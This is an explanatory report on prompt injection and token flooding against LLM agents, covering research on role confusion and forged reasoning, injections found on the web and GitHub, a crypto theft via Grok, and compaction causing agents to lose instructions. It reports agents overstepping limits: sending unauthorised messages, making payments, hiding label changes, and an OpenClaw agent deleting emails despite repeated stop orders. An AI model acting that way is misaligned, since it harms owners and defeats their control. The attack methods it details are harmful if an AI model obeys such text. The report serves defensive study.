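# Prompt injection and token flooding attacks on LLM agents, and what approval gates and model choice do against them

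## How an agent reads text, takes actions and uses tokens

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. An agent is a large language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. The software returns the results as more text, which the model uses to choose the next step.

Much of what an agent reads comes from people its owner doesn't know, which allows two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into text that reaches the model, and the model follows them. In token flooding, an attacker makes the agent take in or produce far more text than its task needs, which can weaken the effect of the agent's own instructions or raise the cost of running it. Two common defences are to require someone's approval before the agent acts and to choose a model that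 more often ignores injected instructions. How much either defence helps depends largely on where in the agent's loop it acts.

### An email assistant at work

For example, the owner of a small firm might have an assistant of this kind that can search the firm's mailbox, open messages and send replies. The owner types a request for it to answer the latest message from the printing supplier and say that payment will go out on Friday.

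The assistant's developer has already written a system prompt, the standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The software joins the system prompt, a description of each tool and the owner's request, and sends the result to the model. The model has no access to the mailbox and can only produce text. Here it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the details to use, which the software carries out. This first call requests a search on the supplier's name. The software runs the search and adds the list of matching messages to the conversation.

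The model then runs again with the list in its input and outputs a call to open the newest message. The software fetches the text. On the third pass, the model outputs a call to send a reply with the Friday date, and the software sends it and adds a confirmation. On the fourth pass, nothing is left to do, so the model writes a sentence to the owner. That output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

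Commercial agents work in much the same way. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for Claude developers, describes the same cycle. A quick question may take one or two turns, while a complex programming task can chain dozens of tool calls. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, also includes an optional lookup in a document database before the model responds and optional written reasoning before it calls a tool. With or without these steps, whatever a tool returns joins the text that the model reads next.

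### One sequence, sent again and again

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. On a screen, a conversation with an agent looks like separate messages from separate parties, but the model receives "just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Software converts the messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens, which mark where the system prompt, the user's words or the model's earlier output begin. Mistral, a French model developer, has similar markers for the beginning and end of tool results.

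These markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Different models use different ones, and Hugging Face warns that a model does drastically worse with the wrong set. The markers are therefore a weaker boundary than a programmer might expect. An ordinary program can take commands and data through separate channels, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent holds everything in a single context with separators in between. They class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted. In the email example, the supplier's message is a tool result that comes after the owner's request in the same sequence.

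The model also keeps nothing from one pass to the next. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that a chat model does not "remember" a conversation; the software joins all the messages into one prompt each time. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a two-word greeting with its markers uses 12 input tokens, and the model's reply uses 6 output tokens. The next request contains the greeting, the reply and one short new question, and uses 30 input tokens.

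In the email assistant's four-pass task, the model receives the system prompt four times and the supplier's message, once opened, twice. If the assistant had opened that message at the start of a fifty-step job, the model would have received it about fifty times, which is why one long text can cost much more than its length suggests. Caching makes the unchanged opening of a sequence cheaper to process again, and Anthropic has a beta feature that stores the conversation on its side, so each new request carries only the new messages. But the model still works from the whole conversation.

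That conversation has to fit the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Everything in the session counts towards it, including the tool descriptions, and Anthropic notes that one big file can take up thousands of tokens in a single turn. When a session nears the limit, the software can apply compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary. The summary loses some detail, and Anthropic warns developers that this may include specific instructions from early in the conversation. The system prompt isn't lost because it is sent with every request, but an instruction the owner gave an hour ago, such as that nothing should go to the bank without a phone call first, may be.

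### When the email contains instructions

Suppose the supplier's message includes a passage meant for the assistant, telling it to forward other messages from the mailbox to an outside address. If the model outputs a tool call to do this, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, which means using text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. This injection is indirect because the text was in content the agent read. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions, as when a visitor to a shop's website tries to make its chatbot do something the developer prohibited.

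The term "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter in May 2022 and caught on after Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed it independently that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, followed instructions inside the text instead. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, a malicious visitor can supply input that the database runs as a command. Programmers reliably prevent this by passing the command and the input separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

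In those early cases the hostile text came from the application's user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered text from other people, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker plants where an application will later fetch them. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Email was among the delivery routes they listed, and it is unusually easy to use because the attacker need only send a message and wait. They also noted that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could spread the injected text to other mailboxes, as a computer worm does. Research has since moved toward indirect injection, which is the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025. The other 17 concern direct injection.

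People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules, for instance to obtain information the model is trained to withhold. Willison (2024) complained about the confusion. Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe jailbreaking as an attack on safety filters inside the model and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Even specialists used the terms loosely for a while. OWASP's *LLM01*, an early reference entry on prompt injection, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for the direct form.

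In a jailbreak, the request is usually objectionable, so a model that has learned to refuse objectionable requests has some protection. Forwarding an email is a routine task for an assistant. It is wrong in the example because the owner never asked for it, and a model that is very good at refusing to explain how to make a weapon can still miss that.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose ranked lists of security risks many developers use as a checklist. OWASP (2026) again ranked prompt injection first in the latest edition of its list for language-model applications, published in August. OWASP's definition is broader than the one above. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even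 when a legitimate user supplies it.

The ranking deserves some caution. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners fear, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

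### When the text is simply too much

An attacker can also do harm by giving a model too much to process. The nearest OWASP category is "unbounded consumption". Sauter's *Beyond DoS* recounts that it replaced an older entry on denial of service in the 2025 edition. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as a weakness that lets users use a model excessively. Its examples include floods of input of varying length, input that repeatedly overflows the context window, and "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the victim's charges on a pay-per-use service. The category also covers copying a model through mass queries, which is a different problem. The category rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 list, and Invicti reports that the emphasis has moved to cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to make the victim's model do a great deal of expensive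 work.

"Token flooding" is a practitioners' term with no settled definition. MindStudio's *AI Agent Security*, a blog post from a company that sells agent-building software, calls it a resource exhaustion attack, which suggests a problem of cost or capacity. But the post then describes a different harm, in which a mass of irrelevant text drowns out the agent's instructions. Both harms are real, but they need different remedies, so it helps to name them separately.

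In this report, token flooding means making an agent read or produce far more tokens than its task needs. It is called context flooding when the agent's own instructions are lost or lose influence, and token exhaustion, also known as denial of wallet, when the result is cost, delay or a stopped service. One attack can do both. If the supplier's message came with an attachment of several hundred pages, the owner's short request would become a tiny part of what the model reads, and the model would process the attachment again on every later pass. Token exhaustion can happen even when the model follows its owner's instructions, as when the owner asks about a message and the assistant reads its very long attachment to answer.

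### Where the two defences act

The injected email does its damage only if the model outputs the call that forwards the owner's messages and the software then carries it out. Model choice affects the first step, and an approval gate affects the second.

Some models follow injected text more often than others. Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. If a tester plants instructions in 200 emails and the agent acts on 10 of them, the rate is 5%. That rate applies only to those 200 attempts, and a more skilful attacker may succeed more often.

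An approval gate holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. Anthropic writes that the model determines which tools to call, but the developer controls "whether those calls are allowed to execute". The developer can let some tools run freely, block others and require approval for the rest, so an email assistant might search and open messages without approval but stop before it sends anything. Some products replace the person with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. After a refusal, the agent's model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

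OWASP now leans towards controls of this second kind. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, argued in the September announcement from OWASP (2026) that defenders have to assume AI will sometimes be fooled, and put enforceable limits on what these systems can access and do. A gate can stop the forwarded mail even after the model has been fooled, provided that whoever answers the request notices what is wrong with it.

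An approval gate on tool calls also misses some effects of an attack. Greshake and colleagues list false email summaries among the possible effects of injection, and an assistant that misreports a message to its owner has made no tool call for anyone to refuse. A gate on sending comes too late to prevent token flooding, because by the time a request reaches the owner, the model has already read the attachment and the firm has already paid for the tokens. A gate on opening messages would come early enough, but the owner would have to decide about each message before knowing what was in it.

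## How injected instructions take control of an agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's Atlas web browser. OpenAI had trained a second model to search for such attacks, and that model found this one in testing. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the agent. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

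### From the planted text to the final reply

The attacker first needs a place to put the text. To reach an inbox, they only need its address. On GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, anyone with an account can file a bug report, and many projects now run agents that read and sort those reports. The text must also stay there until the agent reads it, so attackers often hide it from people. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found bug reports whose source text contained comments that GitHub never displays, so the people who run the project see an ordinary report while their agent also receives the hidden comments.

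Next, the agent has to read the text during a task, and the hidden part has to reach the model. The attacker rarely controls the task, so it helps to put the text where agents look during many tasks, such as near the top of an inbox or a page of search results. The software that fetches the page can stop the attack at this step by removing the hidden text. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks from GitHub against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Once they removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any. However, many projects use the same kind of comment to coordinate their own agents, so removing the comments would disrupt that coordination.

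For the attack to work, the model must then treat the injected text as an instruction rather than as information about what an email or web page contains. This is the least intuitive stage, and most of the research is about it.

Even then, the attack works only if the agent has a tool that can do what the attacker wants and the software carries out the call. An assistant that can read mail but not send it, for example, can't resign on anyone's behalf. In nine of the 43 GitHub attacks, the attacker must have read the project's configuration files first, because the attack named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in those files.

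Finally, the user sees a reply that looks normal, though not every attack needs this. The resignation letter does its harm even if the user notices a minute later that the out-of-office reply is missing. Concealment matters more when the attacker wants continued access or wants a change to survive review. In three of the GitHub cases, the injected text asked an agent to change the labels on another item and hide that it had done so. Concealment is easier with agents because many users read only the final message and never look at the tool calls before it.

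### Why a model takes data for instructions

A model is supposed to use the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's words and tool results to decide which text to obey. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these markers.

The researchers took ordinary passages of web text and wrapped identical copies of each in the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, tool result, the model's reply, and the private reasoning that many models write before replying. They recorded the numbers the model computes internally for each token, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers which role's markers surrounded the passage. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only how the markers affect those numbers.

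The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no markers, the average was 83%. When they marked the whole conversation as the user's words, it was 85% again, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%. The result depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on the markers.

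In a second test, closer to an agent reading someone else's email, Ye and colleagues moved the user's words in 200 real conversations into the markers for tool results. If the markers worked, the probe should have identified the text as tool output. Across four models, it still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. They call this role confusion, where text that sounds like a trusted source gets the authority of that source.

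To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, the researchers inserted passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning into text from outside. Six OpenAI models almost never complied with harmful requests in standard tests, but they complied about 60% of the time when the forged reasoning was added. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument evidently made little difference. When the researchers had another model rewrite the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

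Forged reasoning also made injected instructions more effective against agents. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets. The plain instruction worked 26% of the time on one model and 0% to 2% of the time on the others. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

Forged reasoning is an unusual attack, so the researchers also ran 1,000 attempts with an ordinary injected command. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied, including its claims about who was speaking. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time when it gave the highest. The probe measured this probability before the model produced any output.

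This last result is a correlation, and some wordings might raise both the probe's reading and the success rate for an unrelated reason. Ye and colleagues checked the most obvious such reason, the role that the surrounding text claimed, and the correlation held after they accounted for it. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence of cause, though a rewrite can change more than style. The main limitation is the narrow range of models tested. The probes ran on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest models, and all six models in the forged-reasoning tests came from one developer.

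Many models now resist most textbook injections, which is surprising if they identify sources this badly. Ye and colleagues think the models have learned to recognise familiar attacks. If so, they should score well on standard tests and poorly when an attack looks different.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *On Task, Off Track*. Most tests use injections that tell the model to abandon its task and do something unrelated, but theirs left the task mostly intact and corrupted one part of it. For example, if the user wants an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, the injected text asks for one that gives the time as 11. All seven models they tested were more vulnerable to these injections than to unrelated instructions. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against injection, the attack success rate rose from 3.2% for unrelated instructions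 to 36.7% for corrupted answers, with three attempts allowed per task. The model that wrote the attacks could see the user's request and a correct answer, both of which real attackers would often have to guess.

### When the same sentence can be legitimate or hostile

Even a model that always knew where its text came from might be unable to tell a legitimate request from an attack. Suppose an email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should probably process the refund if the approval is real, but if it isn't, the email is attempted fraud. The email's wording and the sender's place in the conversation are the same in both cases.

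*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) builds its argument on cases like this. It draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The paper applies the same questions to an agent's actions, where the conditions depend mostly on what the user has delegated.

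They tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, for instance under company policy. In the other, it made no such claim, though it might say that an automated reply would be fine. Some users asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Others asked it to reply, so sending was correct whichever email it had read.

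The researchers first gave the emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers from Meta that scan text for injections. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen email that claims authority than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

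Meta trained the classifiers to spot the typical vocabulary of injections, and the researchers deliberately kept that vocabulary out of both versions, so these numbers are weak evidence of how well the classifiers catch ordinary attacks. A new classifier trained to detect claims of authority might score very well on these pairs, but even with an AUROC of 0.99 it would block true claims along with false ones, which is the main difficulty.

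Nakibly and Babo used a language model to sort hidden text on GitHub, and it labelled 1,019 items as attacks. Reviewers checked these by hand and confirmed 32, or 3%. Another 101 were notes from projects to their own agents, written in the same commanding tone as an attack. To tell these notes from attacks, the reviewers had to look up who wrote each one and whose agent would read it.

Agents did poorly on the emails as well. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. But it also replied to 49.8% of those that didn't, so the false claim accounted for only about four percentage points. Most of the unwanted replies came from the model ignoring the limits of the user's request, with or without an attacker. Meta SecAlign did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1% respectively, perhaps because its training had covered what injections look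 like rather than who had authorised what.

### Whether anyone can prevent it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the claim in the email is true and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker has invented the claim. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. For example, an agent that acts on 10% of such messages will refuse 90% of the genuine ones.

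The proof applies to any way of deciding, not only to filters, so a far more capable model with the same information would face the same trade-off. But it doesn't show that injection is impossible to prevent, because it holds only while the two situations look the same to the assistant. The assistant can tell them apart if it can check the approval in the company's records or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and note that the proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

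Many attacks also don't involve the hard case. The GitHub attacks most often aimed to make an agent reveal its passwords and access keys. Probably no project would want its bug-sorting agent to do that for a stranger, so a developer can forbid it.

Some of the paper's other experiments support this conclusion, including one in which nobody was attacking the agents. In 100 scenarios, an email thread combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. When given only a general description of its job, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero. Much of what looks like vulnerability to deception may come from vague instructions, which users can improve.

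An injection attack can succeed far more often when the attacker keeps revising it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, see how the assistant responded, and revise them. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases. With up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three separate runs, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common successful method was to make a false approval appear to come from the user, which the assistant accepted as the user's own words. This closely resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

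One defence is to stop the agent from acting on anything it reads. Wang and colleagues suspect that many published defences score well this way, because the usual tests rarely include tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads. They built a test with such tasks, such as following a configuration file or choosing the next step based on what a document says. None of the eight defences they tried was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

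By the end of 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, had published a similar view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous, because a language model only predicts the next token and prompt injection may never have a comparable fix. The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with powers of its own that outsiders can always trick into using on their behalf. It advises developers to assume that this will happen and limit the damage. For instance, a model that reads text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger would. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

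OpenAI wrote two weeks later that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It was more hopeful about reducing the risk by using its own models to find new attacks and training the agent against them. It also asked users to give narrow instructions and check confirmation requests carefully, which leaves part of the defence to them. Google's security team made the same point in April 2026, when Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

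The NCSC is pessimistic for a different reason than Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. Its concern is how current models work. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that models represent who is speaking, but from cues that an attacker can copy, and a better training method might change that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's problem would remain, because an agent needs some way to check whether the head of department really approved the refund, and no training method could tell it that.

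### Where the text enters and what it is for

Wang and colleagues' review of 78 papers is the best overview of the attacks that researchers have studied. It sorts the 37 attack papers by how the attacker produces the text and records where the text enters. In addition to direct and indirect injection, it describes a supply-chain route, in which the attacker plants text in the model's training data or in a document database that the agent consults. This route is harder to guard against than a suspicious email because developers usually trust both sources.

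Thirty of the papers concern attacks on integrity, which change what the agent does or concludes. Some of these attacks hijack the agent's actions, while others have subtler effects, such as a higher score from an automated reviewer or a better place in search results. Four papers concern attacks on confidentiality, which try to extract private data. Two concern attacks on availability, meaning whether the system stays usable, and the attacks in both target the model's reasoning.

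The review also counts 27 papers in which the attack is hard for a person to notice. In 11 of these, a program searches for odd-looking strings of text that influence the model. In another ten, the attacker buries the instruction in a lot of other material. Fourteen of the 37 papers generate attacks by automated search, but Wang and colleagues found that defences and benchmarks still mainly use handwritten attacks.

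### Attacks outside the laboratory

Until recently, almost all the evidence came from researchers attacking their own test systems. In 2026, several large searches for injections planted by other people found many, most of them fairly harmless.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. The archive alone had roughly one for every 100,000 addresses. Site owners had written most of the injections themselves, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors. About 1,500 of the full set tried to improve somebody's reputation. Most of the injections were copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the total. The search relied on known English phrases, so it would have missed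 anything more original.

The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of these injections, in 5,200 runs. Small models that received the page as plain text followed the injected text most often, in up to 8% of cases. Plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Commercial closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

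Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mainly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to deter AI readers. One deterrent sent visiting agents to a page that never stops loading text. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the total may still be very small. The malicious examples were crude, and many looked like experiments.

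GitHub is a more tempting target because agents there often hold access keys. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, mostly from 2026. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text written for AI systems, but only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal an agent's secrets, 16 to use the agent for some other job, and eight to forge its verdict, for example by getting a bug report past an automated check. Stealing secrets was the most common aim, yet only four of the 37 papers in Wang and colleagues' review study attacks with that aim.

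Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects owned by large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Security researchers probably carried out some of them. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and the typical account behind an attack was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo reasonably still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. All of these figures are counts of attempts, and the 19% success rate comes from the replay, not from the projects themselves.

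The most openly criminal attempts came from two campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July 2026. In the first, a website posing as software documentation carried hidden instructions for visiting agents to buy a $3 licence. In the second, a fake version of a cryptocurrency site included text telling agents that it was the genuine one. Zscaler tested 26 models on both sites for *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Four made the payment, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Two accepted the fake site as genuine, but none did when they could also see the real one.

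Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the result of a sandbox test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reported that none of the payments matched the small sum requested on the website. They may well have come from older scams on human victims. The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. Its entry on the campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that agents made unauthorised payments and users lost money, but Zscaler's own report contains no confirmed case of either.

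A theft in May 2026 is a much stronger example of real harm. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a coded message on the social network X to Grok, the network's chatbot, which was linked to Bankrbot, an agent able to move cryptocurrency. A wallet linked to Grok lost three billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The OECD summary is also AI-generated, but Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, gives a matching account with more detail. Grok decoded the message, which seemed harmless, and Bankrbot treated Grok's output as a valid command and transferred the tokens. The attacker sold them immediately. About 80% of the money came back after DRB holders identified the attacker.

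## How large volumes of text weaken an agent's instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway. In screenshots that Willison republished, Yue sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", and it kept going. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), another AI-generated summary, it deleted hundreds of emails and Yue had to intervene physically.

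This was an accident, not an attack. Yue said the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but "my real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction", which lost her instruction. She wasn't certain of this diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but may have missed something.

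A large volume of text can weaken an agent's instructions in three ways. Compaction may lose them, the software may cut them off with the oldest text, or they may stay in place but have less influence as the surrounding text grows. An attacker could try to cause any of these, but nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary long sessions.

### Cutting off the oldest text

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the simplest fix is truncation, in which the software drops the oldest messages and sends the model the rest. Many systems keep the system prompt, but they drop the owner's first request early because it is among the oldest messages.

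Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed standing instructions in the first message of sessions about 100,000 tokens long. When the software kept only the last five turns, almost none of the instructions survived. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a company rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the firm, and later asked them to break it. Truncation, the worst of four ways of shortening the conversation, led to violations in 38% of trials. Keeping the oldest turn as well as the newest ones reduced this to zero, but only because the oldest turn contained the rule. It would not have protected a rule that the owner added halfway through.

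### Leaving an instruction out of the summary

Compaction is less drastic because it replaces older text with a summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), many systems compact well before the context window is full because models tend to perform worse on long inputs. The software then sends the model only the compacted text, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains. If the summary includes the task of cleaning up an inbox but omits the instruction to wait for permission, the model has no reason to wait.

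Wang, Zhang and colleagues re-created Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, and the software compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue", so they were not 100 independent trials, but the result still makes Yue's explanation plausible.

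Their larger tests used several summarising models and three kinds of session. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. In one set of agent sessions, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the sessions grew to 100,000. GPT-5.4-mini, tested at 220,000 tokens, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the kind of session. Calling an instruction important or repeating it helped somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

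Chen tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and none broke the rule while they could see it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials. They broke it in 38% of trials where the summary had left the rule out, and in none where the summary included it. Agents that had never received the rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time, so compaction seems mostly to return an agent to what it would have done anyway.

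How often the agent broke the rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An owner who picks a careful model for the agent may therefore gain little if a different model writes the summaries.

Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which inflated the headline figure. When the limit was 300 words, the summaries kept the rule 88% of the time and violations fell to 7%. But a standard summarising component from LangMem, a memory library for agents, led to violations in 70% of trials with GLM-5.1 and 95% with DeepSeek-V4, though each model had only 20 trials.

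Compaction had no effect on rules in a preserved system prompt, but it raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was an instruction from the user. It mostly weakened rules specific to one company, which the owner needs to state, whereas models tend to refuse something like disclosing a customer's social security number even without a reminder.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated the effect of compaction itself from the effect of what the summary omits. The five models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna, took no unauthorised actions when the summary kept the limits on what they could do, but took them in 87% of runs when it left the limits out. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% measures the effect of an omission, not how often omissions happen. However, *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) collects complaints from users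 whose coding agents, after compaction, stopped following standing instructions or acted on plans still awaiting approval.

### Following an instruction less reliably

In the remaining case, dilution, the model receives the full instruction along with a lot of other text, and follows it less often.

Early research on long inputs mostly tested whether models could find a fact in the text. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites RULER, a 2024 test of 17 models all advertised as having context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Only half performed satisfactorily at that length. Newer models are much better at this. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about the contents of an invented encyclopaedia. Their recall stayed near perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then dropped sharply.

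*LEAPS* (2026) found that models were much worse at tracking changing information in inputs of 128,000 tokens than in inputs of 8,000, while their recall of facts declined far less. Performance can also drop suddenly. In *ATLAS* (2026), which covered 26 models at up to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, while some other models declined gradually. The size of a model's context window is therefore a poor guide to how much text it can handle well.

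*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured obedience directly, which neither kind of test does. In a scripted debugging session, the agent read a file of formatting rules near the start, and the software later added descriptions of 20 unneeded tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. Over the same stretch, it always included a required incident number. If that pattern holds for security rules, an owner who checks only that the agent still performs required actions could miss that it has started performing prohibited ones.

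This result may not apply to rules that protect passwords. The test used a rule against bullet points, and its final request was for a detailed report, which invites them. The rules also came from a file the agent read, not from the system prompt. Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. Gamage also tried neutral text of similar length on two other models and attributed 62% to 100% of the effect to the added text's subject, which is the strongest reason to doubt that volume is to blame. The longest sessions reached only about 35,000 tokens.

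*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found much less decline in ordinary conversation. Averaged over seven models, the share of replies that both answered the request and followed an earlier rule was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling from 64% to 54%. In a follow-up with 72 replies at each point, the other six models scored 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three replies. In 88.6% of failures, the model could still state the rule it had just broken, so asking an agent whether it remembers an instruction is a poor test of whether it will follow it.

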